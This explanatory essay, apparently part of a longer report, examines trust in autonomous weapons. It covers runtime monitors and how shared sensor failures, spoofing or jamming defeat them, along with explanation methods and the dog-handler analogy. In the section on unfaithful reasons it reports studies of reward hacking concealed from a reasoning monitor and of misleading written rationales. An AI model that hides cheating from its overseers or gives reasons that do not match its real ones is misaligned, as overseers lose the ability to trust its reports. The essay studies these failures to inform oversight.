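Even a good monitor's catch rate can fall from 90 per cent to 50. This happens if about 44 per cent of the errors come from something that blinds both the weapon and the monitor, such as smoke over a shared camera, and the monitor still catches 90 per cent of the rest. Testers may overlook this if they measure the catch rate by feeding faults into the controller while the camera works perfectly.

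Blocking legitimate attacks is also a drawback. If the monitor wrongly stops 5 per cent of the 9,900 legitimate attacks, it blocks 495, more than five for each wrongful attack that the better monitor prevents. Judging by what the F-16 pilots said about false alarms, soldiers would be tempted to switch the monitor off.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, warns that shared failures of sensing, modelling or timing can undermine both the permission to act and the fallback. Separate sensors help if they work in the emergency the monitor is meant for. One night in December 2020, an F-16 pilot over Michigan became disoriented in cloud and died when his aircraft dived into a forest. It lacked Auto GCAS and had only an older function that warns the pilot of the ground. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021), this function would have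 given no warning because it relied on a radar altimeter under the fuselage. In such an extreme dive and bank, the ground was outside the altimeter's field of view.

Auto GCAS might not have saved him either. He had lost satellite navigation and was trying to realign his inertial navigation system, which estimates position from the aircraft's own movements. Auto GCAS needs good navigation data and is supposed to disengage without it.

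The same dependence weakens the limit on area, which otherwise looks like the easiest limit to guarantee. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite signals, the controller and the monitor may both place the drone inside its box when it is over a town. Inertial navigation resists false signals, but its errors grow over time. The investigators give a drift of 0.8 nautical miles an hour for a fully aligned F-16 system. After an hour on similar equipment, a weapon could be about a kilometre and a half from its calculated position, so its owners would need to move every side of the box inward by that distance.

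### Noticing that the context has changed

David Danks, the philosopher who helped set out the paradox of trust in adaptive weapons, told Increment that engineers are very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but less good at building ones that can detect which context they are in or when it has changed. For that reason, he did not expect that there would soon be fully autonomous weapons that people could trust for long periods in uncontrolled environments.

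*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves a result that helps explain the difficulty. It constructs two models that are identical except that the second also responds to a cue that never appears in the test data. Every score calculated from their test results, including accuracy and confidence, is the same for both, but the second model goes wrong when the cue appears in use. An examiner can tell them apart beforehand only by looking at how they work inside.

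A monitor can still check for distribution shift while the system is running. Shakhovska and colleagues built one that measures how far conditions have shifted and withholds an answer when the shift is too large. On civilian data it cut errors by 28 per cent, but most remained. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a monitor for swarms of surveillance drones that reports "unknown" when poor communications leave it without enough evidence, so that nobody mistakes silence for an all-clear. Its designers have so far evaluated it in simulation.

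Monitors would not flag some changes of context as unusual. If families return to an evacuated area, as on the plateau in the assurance-case example, a weapon there is still within all its limits and its cameras may show nothing unfamiliar. A short time limit is a crude but practical safeguard, because the approval expires before much can change and someone then has to check the area again.

### When there is no safe fallback

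A runtime monitor needs a safe fallback for the machine when it intervenes. Hobbs and colleagues mention stopping for a ground vehicle, circling for an aircraft and a stable orbit for a spacecraft. For a weapon, the natural fallback is to hold fire, which usually protects bystanders. But holding fire does not protect a ship's crew from a missile ten seconds away, and a monitor that blocks the gun by mistake may be as deadly to them as a gun that fires at the wrong target.

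A monitor may also be too late to divert a weapon. Suppose a munition dives at 80 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at 30 metres per second squared. It needs about 1.2 seconds to move its point of impact by 20 metres, so over roughly the last 90 metres the monitor can no longer steer it clear of a child who runs into the road. Even if the monitor diverts it earlier, the munition still lands somewhere, with a live warhead unless its designers have given it a way to disarm.

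The enemy can also exploit the fallback. Danks remarks that if a weapon has an off button, the adversary will try very hard to push it. If a drone turns for home whenever it loses satellite navigation, the enemy can send it back with a cheap jammer. Without the fallback, jamming would no longer turn the drone around, but the drone would continue its mission without knowing where it is.

### What tight limits cost

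Defenders of hard limits can reply that ship defence is well suited to this approach, as it is to testing. Engineers can limit the gun to fast objects on a collision course within a few kilometres, and no surrendering soldier meets that description. For such a weapon, checked limits and a good test record may give the crew most of the grounds they need to trust it.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse an enemy missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. A limit on where the gun could fire would have protected the battleship but left a gap through which a missile could come.

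Every limit reduces the weapon's military value in this way. If the ship's gun ignores slow objects to spare helicopters, it will also ignore slow attack drones. On land, the loss is greatest against an enemy who moves. A column of vehicles travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses a box 10 kilometres wide in 15 minutes, so a drone that takes 20 minutes to arrive may find nothing to attack. To be sure of including the column whichever way it went, the commander would have to approve a circle about 13 kilometres in radius around its last known position. The circle would cover about 560 square kilometres instead of 100, and would contain perhaps five or six times as many civilians.

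## Explanations of the weapon's decisions

Even tight limits leave the weapon some choices. A drone confined to one valley for half an hour still has to choose which vehicles to attack. If Roff and Danks are right, soldiers nearby need to know why it attacks one and spares another, because people predict what others will do in new situations by understanding why they act as they do. Explanations of the weapon's decisions might provide part of that understanding. Browne and Bailey want armed forces to check whether an AI system gives an adequate rationale for its outputs before fielding it, although they accept that tracing an output through a complex network may be impossible.

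### Transparency for engineers, operators and investigators

"Transparency" can mean a design that engineers can inspect, an explanation that an operator sees before or during an attack, or a record that investigators examine afterwards. A weapon can have any one of these without the others.

Engineers may have all the code of a neural network and the millions of numbers it learned in training, and still be unable to work out why it labelled a lorry as a tank. Richard and colleagues note that even the developers of the most advanced AI models cannot interpret the models' internal mechanisms, so they evaluate them mainly by observing how they behave.

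An operator needs a much simpler explanation, one that a tired soldier can take in from a small screen. With an autonomous weapon, nobody may be able to read it, because the weapon needs no approval for each attack and jamming may have cut the radio link. An explanation can still help a supervisor who is able to stop the attack, or a commander who looks at how the weapon classifies sample images before deciding where to send it.

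A record stores what the weapon sensed, calculated and did. Investigators have months to study it, so it can be far too detailed for an operator to use. A drone could keep perfect records of what its network calculated even if nobody understood how the network worked.

### Four explanations of one mistake

A drone's camera might find a combine harvester at the edge of a wheat field, with its long grain-unloading pipe sticking out like a gun barrel. The drone's classifier might then label the harvester a tank, with a score of 0.94 out of 1. Engineers have several ways to explain this output.

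One way to explain a decision is to highlight the parts of the image that mattered most. The software covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how far the tank score falls. Suppose it has mistaken a piece of farm machinery for a tank. If covering the machine's pipe cuts the score from 0.94 to 0.30, while covering the wheels cuts it only to 0.90, the software colours the pipe red. Other versions calculate how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel. An operator who knows farm machinery might spot the mistake at once. An operator who expects a tank may see a gun barrel coloured red, because the highlighting doesn't show whether the pipe is good evidence of a tank.

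A related method, SHAP, divides the credit for a score among several cues. Suppose the score is 0.10 with no cues, 0.60 with the barrel shape alone, 0.30 with engine heat alone and 0.94 with both. The barrel shape raises the score by 0.50 if it is added first and by 0.64 if it is added second, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.57. By the same calculation, engine heat gets 0.27. The two shares add up to 0.84, which is how much the cues together raised the score.

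The drone could also just display its confidence, 94 per cent. That figure is accurate if 94 per cent of the objects that receive it are tanks. It may be accurate on a range full of tanks and badly wrong over farmland, where there are few. Users also have to know what to do with the number. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* asks what a "59% chance of attack" would mean to someone deciding whether to use lethal force.

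A third approach is to use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski et al., 2026) describes a decision tree for soldiers who guard checkpoints against suicide bombers. If an approaching vehicle has more than one occupant, the soldier treats it as civilian. If the driver is alone and does not slow down, the soldier treats the vehicle as hostile. If a lone driver does slow down, the soldier looks for other signs of a threat, such as an intelligence warning. In earlier research by two of the team, this tree produced 60 per cent fewer false alarms than unaided soldiers did.

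A drone could follow a similar rule and attack only vehicles with tracks, a gun barrel and a hot engine. Anyone could read the rule, but a neural network would still have to classify the harvester's pipe as a gun barrel or something else, and the mistake would be hidden in that step.

Finally, a language model could write out reasons, such as that the vehicle has a long barrel and a heavy hull and is parked at the edge of cover as if to fire. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but a model can produce one as easily for a wrong label as for a correct one. In some systems, the language model puts another program's calculations into words. In others, it explains its own prediction, with no guarantee that the text matches how it made that prediction.

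### DARPA's explainable AI programme

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the best-known effort to develop such methods. It wanted models that were easier to explain but no less accurate, and explanations that would help people understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them. Its research teams worked on helping analysts sift through large amounts of data and helping operators supervise autonomous machines.

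David Gunning, who had launched the programme, and colleagues reviewed its results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). The teams had tested their systems on more than 10,000 people. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave decisions alone. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. The teams also reported that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. This result matters most for weapons, because a supervisor has to catch mistaken attacks, but more recent experiments mostly suggest the opposite.

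### Do people make better decisions?

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues gave students a task designed with advice from Australia's defence research agency. The students had up to 24 or 30 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of detection. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 80 per cent of the time. A basic display showed how the aid weighted the three factors. A fuller one added charts of its calculations, with a symbol for each condition, such as rain, that it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked the rain, its symbol was missing, so an attentive student could catch the error.

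In the first experiment, with 73 students, the fuller display raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 88 to 92 per cent. It did not help students reject wrong ones in that experiment or in a second one with 88 students. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments of this type, the fuller display helped people distinguish good advice from bad, but the gain came from accepting more good advice. Students who could choose between the displays asked for the fuller one on only about 41 per cent of missions. In the first experiment, they asked for it no more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

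The recommendation may discourage checking. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, 2025) gave 142 students a similar task with and without recommendations. With recommendations, students chose faster and more accurately but were worse at noticing errors in the information on the screen. Removing the recommendation is not an easy remedy, though, because the extra information significantly improved students' choices only when it came with a recommendation.

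*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of wrong advice more directly. Its 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. They made a first judgement, saw the detection software's assessment and then made a final decision. One group got no explanation, one got a dashboard of charts, and one got a chatbot that put the same evidence into words.

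| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Wrong first judgements corrected after right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first judgements kept after wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate overall. But the software was right about 14 of the 20 alerts, so a person who always agreed with it would have scored 70 per cent, doing nearly as well as the people with explanations. People with the chatbot who were right at first nearly always gave up the right answer after receiving wrong advice. The participants were auditing past events, which is easier than supervising an attack.

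Researchers at the US Army's research laboratory and two universities found no gain in people's accuracy when a language model gave written reasons for its predictions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the model's prediction, and most also saw its reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral reasons made people follow the predictions more often than predictions alone did. Further analysis suggested that reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones. The tasks were civilian. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, dates from 2024, but newer models write more fluently, which is unlikely to make people more suspicious.

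Stating the system's confidence has not solved the problem either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students did the vehicle task, about half of them with an aid that marked each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The students with this aid rejected more of the low-confidence advice, including advice that was right, and did no better overall. More accurate confidence estimates might help. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports that people relied more appropriately on a classifier that estimated its own competence more accurately, though only eight people took part in each round.

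Simple models did better in a separate experiment. Keller and colleagues had 186 people, nearly all civilians, classify vehicles in videos of a checkpoint, with roughly 17 to 27 seconds before each vehicle arrived. Each person used the short tree, a longer tree or a risk table, all of which gave identical classifications. People misapplied the short tree about 10 per cent of the time and the other two about 13 per cent. In a surprise memory test, they reproduced 98 per cent of the short tree's classifications, against 91 per cent for the longer tree and 82 per cent for the table. The experiment counted departures from the assigned rule as errors, so it shows that people can follow a simple model under pressure but doesn't show whether the model correctly identifies bombers.

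Reviews of the wider research differ on whether transparency improves performance. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites an analysis of 89 experiments in which transparency reduced errors and increased speed, but may have made people rely too much on a system that was wrong. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, could not conclude from ten studies that transparency improves performance on average.

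Part of the disagreement may come from what the explanations contain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies. Explanations helped people detect deceptive writing but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because in the second task the explanations contained little that readers could not already see. By the same reasoning, highlighting a pipe on a blurred screen helps an operator who had not noticed it but adds little for one who had. The design of the explanation also matters. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), ordinary SHAP explanations pulled people's price estimates towards the model's, while a modified version did not.

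### Reasons that do not match the cause

An explanation can also be false, citing factors that did not produce the output. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed this for image highlighting in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and ran several highlighting methods again. Some methods produced almost the same picture as before. Such a picture cannot show why the network called a vehicle a tank, though it may trace the vehicle's outline neatly.

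Engineers can test an explanation by changing the features it ranks as important and measuring the effect. Nguyen and colleagues used a test of this kind. If *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to its original answer, and *x*ₖ is the same input with the top *k* features replaced by values drawn from the training data, the average drop is

Δₖ = *p*(*x*) − E[*p*(*x*ₖ)]

A large drop in the score suggests that the explanation found features the model uses. The test is less clear for images, because a harvester with a grey square over its pipe looks unlike anything in the training data, which alone may lower the score.

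Written reasons are harder to check. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Training can make such omissions more common. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote about it. The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning. An army could get the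 same result by training a targeting model until its written reasons satisfied military lawyers, because the reasons might improve without any change in the choice of targets.

Researchers can try to study the network's internal activity instead of relying on its written reasons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hard calculation and an answer suggested by the user. The model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to an intermediate result that would produce it, but its written reasoning presented that result as an ordinary calculation. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

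Good test results do not establish that a weapon's explanations are true. Shakhovska and colleagues built two models that match on every test score, although one has a hidden dependence on an extra cue, so an examiner has to certify explanations separately. In their experiments, predictions became unreliable when the data drifted away from the training data, while explanations became unreliable when data were scarce or engineers had compressed the model. Drones often carry compressed networks because their computers are small, so engineers should check the explanations on the version that flies. This check requires access to the network's internal workings. An army that buys a closed model and sees only its outputs would have to rely on its supplier, or on an auditor with access, to look for this kind of fault.

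### Time to read, and what an enemy could learn

A supervisor can't use an explanation, even a true one, if she has no time to read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people spent longer on texts and bar charts than on other explanations, and were also more likely to change their minds after seeing them. The explanations most likely to influence a supervisor may therefore be the ones she has least time to read. If reading an explanation added ten seconds to her decision, a missile ten seconds from her ship would reach it before she had decided.

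But a good format can reduce the delay. *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations on very small screens, found that structured ones delayed people less than unstructured ones. In the pooled experiments of Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display even made correct decisions faster, probably because its charts showed the results of arithmetic that the students would otherwise have done in their heads. Commanders can also study explanations in advance, when there is no hurry. Before sending the drone to a farming district, they could run its classifier on several hundred pictures of local machinery and examine the highlighted regions in each.

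Detailed explanations can also help an enemy deceive the weapon. Nguyen and colleagues' interface offered counterfactuals, which show the smallest change that would produce a different answer. For the harvester, a counterfactual might show that the tank score drops sharply once the pipe is hidden. An enemy tank crew could use the same information and hide their barrel. The checkpoint tree has the same weakness, because armed forces have used it in training and its designers have published it. A bomber who has read it could bring a passenger to avoid being classed as a threat.

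Explanations can also reveal the model itself, as Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019). If a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, a single explanation of how sensitive the output is to each input reveals every weight. Someone who saw only the outputs would need about as many queries as there are inputs. Neural networks take more queries to reconstruct, but explanations sharply reduce that number too.

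Armed forces can keep the detailed explanations with their own engineers and give operators a simpler display. This secrecy provides limited protection because an enemy who captures an intact drone can show it pictures for weeks and find its weaknesses by trial and error. An army that has studied the explanations of its drone's decisions at least has a chance of finding those weaknesses first.

### Wood's case against requiring explanations

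Wood points out that people trust each other without seeing how their minds work. Wood also doubts that explanations can create trust where there was none, because an explanation helps only someone who already trusts it, and the software that produces it may be as opaque as the weapon. If users discover that the weapon's stated reasons are wrong or misleading, they may trust it less than if it had given none. When a weapon offers no reasons, it is at least clear to users that they have to judge for themselves.

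Wood expects explanations to reduce some risks, but he thinks that users learn more from long familiarity, as when a tank commander feels that something is wrong with his vehicle before he can say what.

Psychologists have found that people's explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, which supports his comparison between machines and people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason. Turpin's language models similarly favoured option A and argued for it on other grounds.

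But people's shared background helps them see through each other's bad explanations. An officer who hears a poor excuse from a soldier can still guess at the real causes, such as fear, exhaustion or loyalty to a friend, because he has felt them himself. Nothing in his experience would lead him to guess that a drone had learned to recognise tanks partly by the sand under them. People might therefore reasonably want more explanation from a machine than from a comrade, though the experiments mostly support Wood's caution about whether current methods can provide it.

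### Finding faults and investigating attacks

Explanations have a better record when engineers use them to judge a whole model than when operators use them to judge a single decision. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies for *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). All the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the images had influenced the predictions, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

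Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar fault that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), they examined a classifier that recognised horses well in a standard test. Highlighting showed that it relied on a photographer's tag in the corner of many of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The test score had not revealed the problem because the test pictures also had the tag.

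In both cases people could treat the explanation as a hypothesis and check it. Engineers who suspect that a drone recognises tanks by the sand can photograph tanks on grass and see whether the score falls. If the explanation was false, they have lost only a little time. Researchers are also trying to make it easier to look for such weaknesses outside the laboratory. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), six people with experience of AI used augmented reality to look for weaknesses in object detectors. That is enough people to try out a tool, but too few to measure its benefit.

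Investigators have the same advantage of time if the machine kept a record. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found from the car's data that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her earlier movements each time the label changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

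The investigators could reconstruct this because each stage of the software produced output that a person could read. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering commands would have left no such intermediate output. Weapon designers can make later investigations easier by keeping detection, identification and the decision to attack separate, and recording the output of each.

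Engineers who have the original images and the exact software can also rerun a decision and change one thing at a time, for example by removing the pipe from the picture of the harvester. For an AI agent, they would need the contents of its memory as well. An army that updates its drones every few days would have to keep a copy of every software version it has flown.

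## Trained handlers and joint training

People often learn what to expect of an animal or a machine by working with it for months, even if nobody can explain its behaviour to them. Soldiers might come to understand an autonomous weapon in the same way. Roff and Danks propose three changes that would allow this: a specialist handler, joint training for the weapon and the whole unit, and a new way of developing and buying such weapons. They suggest that armed forces may need all three.

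A handler is a person who trains to work with one autonomous weapon and is responsible for the decision to deploy it. She would learn how the weapon behaves in fog, among livestock or after a hard landing, and would judge whether it is fit for the day's task. Soldiers already know how to trust a person, so the rest of the unit could rely largely on her judgement.

The other soldiers still have to work near the weapon. Roff and Danks suggest that they train with it in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, where they could find out how close it passes to people and what it does when someone steps into its path. The new acquisition process would start earlier, so that everyone understands the weapons and their uses. Designers could tell soldiers when the weapon is meant not to attack, and find out what soldiers do in the field.

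Joint training would not remove Roff and Danks's worry that human ideas of motive may not fit a machine. A squad could finish training confident in a shared but mistaken explanation of why the weapon acts as it does.

### Wood's version of the handler

Wood extends the handler's role to the whole life of the system. Armies have long used animals in war, although nobody can see into a dog's mind and dogs sometimes disobey. Wood prefers to compare autonomous weapons to these animals rather than to child soldiers or centaurs, the comparisons other writers on military AI have used. Child soldiers are too unpredictable to be a good model, and the legal and moral objections to using them distort the discussion. The centaur suggests a machine that extends its operator's will, whereas people worry that an autonomous weapon will act against that will.

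Wood notes that training affects both whether a dog can do a task and how it does it. A hunting retriever told to fetch will race over any obstacle, while a guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe. Someone who buys a trained dog doesn't know its habits, and Wood thinks the same is true of someone who buys a trained AI system.

He therefore wants handlers to be present while engineers train the system. The handlers would get to know the training data, watch the system make mistakes, see how engineers correct them, and try to trick or break the system. In the field, they would decide when it is safe and lawful to "take off the leash", and halt a strike that put civilians at too much risk. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

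This role also addresses the worry about responsibility gaps, cases in which an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people and nobody can fairly be blamed. Wood holds the handler responsible, as a dog handler is for a dog he unmuzzles. Whether this is fair depends on what the handler could have known. If engineers introduced the fault in an update the night before, blaming the handler would shield them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled. Wood's handlers would have more control than most, since they take part in training and repair. An army that made handlers responsible without giving them this access would be adopting only part of his proposal.

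### How military dog teams qualify

About 1,600 military working dogs serve in the American armed forces (U.S. Army, *Dogs on Duty*). A single Air Force squadron in Texas supplies the dogs and teaches their handlers. The dogs' course lasts about 120 days (DVIDS, *Breeding Program Turns Puppies Into Troops*), and the handlers' course lasts 55 days (Ortega, 2024, *341st MWD Graduation Video*).

Wood writes that handlers of combat assault dogs work with them throughout their training. Most detection dogs start training without their future handlers. Under the 2007 edition of the U.S. Army's *Army Regulation 190–12*, which the Army has since replaced, patrol dogs that sniff out explosives or drugs learned the basics this way, and each new pair then trained together for at least 30 consecutive days before seeking certification. Mine-detection dogs and specialised search dogs did learn alongside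 their handlers, and those teams counted as certified when they graduated. The Army evidently thought a handler could miss a dog's initial training but had to train with it before a mission. By analogy, a weapon's handler might not have to take part in its training from the start.

The Army certified the dog and the handler as a team. Examiners had to find that the dog was accurate, that the handler had shown "a clear ability to understand their dog", and that the team could do its job. They could not certify teams they supervised. A team had to requalify every year and whenever the dog changed handlers or the pair spent 35 days apart.

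The Department of the Air Force's *Military Working Dog Program* (2022) has similar rules. A handler normally has one dog and at most two. To be certified, dogs must detect explosives with 95 per cent accuracy and drugs with 90 per cent, and they lose certification if they go 30 days without practising on any one of their substances. If a handler is killed, nobody else can quickly take over the dog without a significant loss of performance. Dogs may also practise clearing buildings with other troops, wearing a muzzle until they are used to the exercise. A unit could practise in the same way with an autonomous weapon that engineers had disarmed.

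The 37th Training Wing's *Military Working Dog Trainer/Kennel Master Course* has each student practise on a dog with several known training deficiencies. Engineers could similarly plant faults in versions of a weapon and test whether handlers notice them.

The rules on biting give a dog much less freedom than an autonomous weapon has. Before releasing the dog, the handler must make sure it has identified the person he wants it to seize, and he must normally be able to see that person. He must then follow the dog as closely as possible and call it off if the person stops or surrenders. He may not release it at someone in a crowd. Because the handler chooses the target, a patrol dog resembles a semi-autonomous weapon more than an autonomous one. The Air Force also classes a bite as less-lethal force. Experience with these teams is therefore weak evidence that a handler could answer for a machine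 that chooses its own targets several kilometres away and kills them.

Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War are a closer precedent. Trainers taught them to carry explosives under German tanks. By many accounts, the dogs had practised with diesel-burning Soviet tanks, and in battle some ran towards Soviet tanks instead of the petrol-burning German ones. Others ran back to their own trenches. The trainers knew their dogs but had not foreseen what the dogs would do once the smells and noises changed.

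### Whether familiarity improves prediction

Wood concedes in a footnote that the "feel" he expects handlers to develop may not make their predictions accurate. He notes that dog owners are not always the best at predicting how dogs will behave, though they do recognise when something is wrong with their own.

Experienced dog handlers can also be misled by their own expectations. In *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit and colleagues had 18 teams search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives, after telling the handlers that there might be some. The handlers reported at least one find in 123 of the 144 searches. One way to catch this error is to include a search with nothing hidden, as the Army and the Air Force require when they test detection dogs.

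A civilian experiment provides some of the best evidence that practice helps people predict a machine. In *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked people to predict how a program would answer questions about pictures and when it would be wrong. Seeing the program's actual answers during practice improved people's predictions, but explanations did not. This supports Wood's view that people can learn to predict an opaque system through familiarity. However, the test pictures were of the same general kind as the practice ones, whereas a handler most needs to predict what a weapon will do in surroundings it has not encountered before.

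*This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of something closer to joint training. Forty infantry Marines were asked to send a small ground robot to scout a courtyard and clear a room. Beforehand, 19 of them "trained" the robot's behaviour in a video game, while the other 21 used the game only to learn what a ready-made robot could do. A hidden researcher actually drove the robot for both groups, and for the first group he imitated the habits each Marine had shown in the game.

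The Marines who thought they had trained the robot spent about 28 per cent longer in the game than the other group but did not trust the robot more. The two groups' average trust scores were 4.8 and 5.0 out of 7, and both groups checked on the robot about 37 times. Twelve of the 19 chose the autonomous mode over remote control, against 9 of the 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An experiment this small might have missed a moderate effect. The Marines were also never asked to predict what the robot would do, so the experiment cannot show whether those who thought they had trained it understood it better.

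Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe a larger field study for the Modern War Institute. Platoons of West Point cadets, 357 cadets in all, took a robot dog called Spot on exercises after being introduced to it for only a couple of minutes. A researcher steered it in response to the cadets' spoken orders. On a quick raid, many platoons gradually came to rely on Spot for scouting, and one cadet said it had prevented a casualty by walking through a mined area. On a mission that began with a long march through thick woods, keen cadets found it slow and noisy and eventually abandoned it.

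The cadets' trust rose and fell with how useful the robot was, which is roughly what calibrated trust requires. But noise is a flaw that anyone can notice within minutes. A weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle once in a thousand times may give its handler no sign of the problem for months, while her confidence grows. If she sees it make 300 independent decisions without a wrongful attack, she can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 100. Helping to shape the weapon might also raise her confidence for poor reasons. Yurkovich and colleagues cite earlier research in which people put more trust in software behaviour they had helped to develop, perhaps because people value what they have built.

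An army could test whether its handlers understand a weapon by asking them to predict what it will do in unfamiliar scenes. Suppose the weapon handles 190 of 200 scenes correctly. A handler who always predicts success will be right 95 per cent of the time without understanding the weapon. Another handler might foresee 6 of the 10 failures and wrongly expect failure in 12 other scenes. She would be right only 92 per cent of the time, but she could prevent more than half of the mistakes. Examiners would have to choose scenes unlike those in the handlers' training, because ordinary exercises mostly repeat situations that commanders already know, while interpersonal trust has to extend to new ones.

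### Expendable drones, swarms and software updates

Wood offers the comparison with dogs only as a starting point. He worries that dogs and machines fail in different ways, and that handlers may grow too fond of a machine meant to be expendable. He cites news reports of one bomb-disposal soldier who had tears in his eyes as he brought in a wrecked robot, and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one.

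To limit such attachment, Wood suggests pairing the handler with the AI program and loading the program into a vehicle or aircraft shortly before use. This also helps with drones that destroy themselves on their first mission, before a handler can get to know them. The handler could lose one every day and keep working with the same program. Unlike a dog handler, she could also run the program through a hundred simulated scenes in an afternoon, and what she learned would apply to every exact copy.

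The same arrangement might make trained handlers practical for swarms. If each of 1,000 drones needed its own handler, and each handler took a course as long as the dog handlers' 55 days, the training would take about 150 person-years. That would defeat the purpose, since the armed forces want swarms partly to reduce the number of people they need. One handler who knew the program could release all 1,000 drones, but if she misjudged the conditions, her mistake would affect the whole swarm. She also could not watch each drone for signs of trouble, and knowing how one drone behaves might not help her predict how hundreds behave together.

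Software updates are harder to deal with. A dog's temperament usually changes slowly, with its handler there to notice, but an update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight, and the handler's experience with it may no longer apply. If she had to train with each new version for 30 days, as the Army's dog teams did before their first certification, a weapon with weekly updates would never be ready. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update could make an AI system more accurate but its users' decisions worse, because the system no longer made the mistakes they had learned to expect.

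Yurkovich and colleagues suggest a way to manage such changes. Their robot would join a unit with basic skills, as a new Marine does, and learn the rest with its human teammates. It would adopt a new behaviour only during a pause in operations, after it had demonstrated the behaviour in simulation and a person had approved it. The handler would then at least know what had changed. But if every squad shaped its own version, each squad would be more familiar with its robot, but no version would have the original's test record. A fault in one squad's version might, however, be less likely to affect the rest of the army.

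Wood's reply is a fair answer to critics who object only that a machine is not a dog. But the comparison is persuasive because armies have so much experience with dog teams. Most of that experience involves one handler who stays near one animal, knows its settled habits and can usually see its target. Each time Wood's approach drops one of these features, less of the experience applies. The modified proposal may still be good, but it needs its own evidence. Wood describes it as a sketch and calls for research on how actual human-machine teams perform.

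### Soldiers in development and buying

Soldiers notice practical problems that designers miss. The West Point cadets complained that Spot was bright yellow as well as noisy, and asked for infrared sensors because they fight at night. Segars and Rovira want designers to consult users repeatedly, since one round of advice soon goes out of date.

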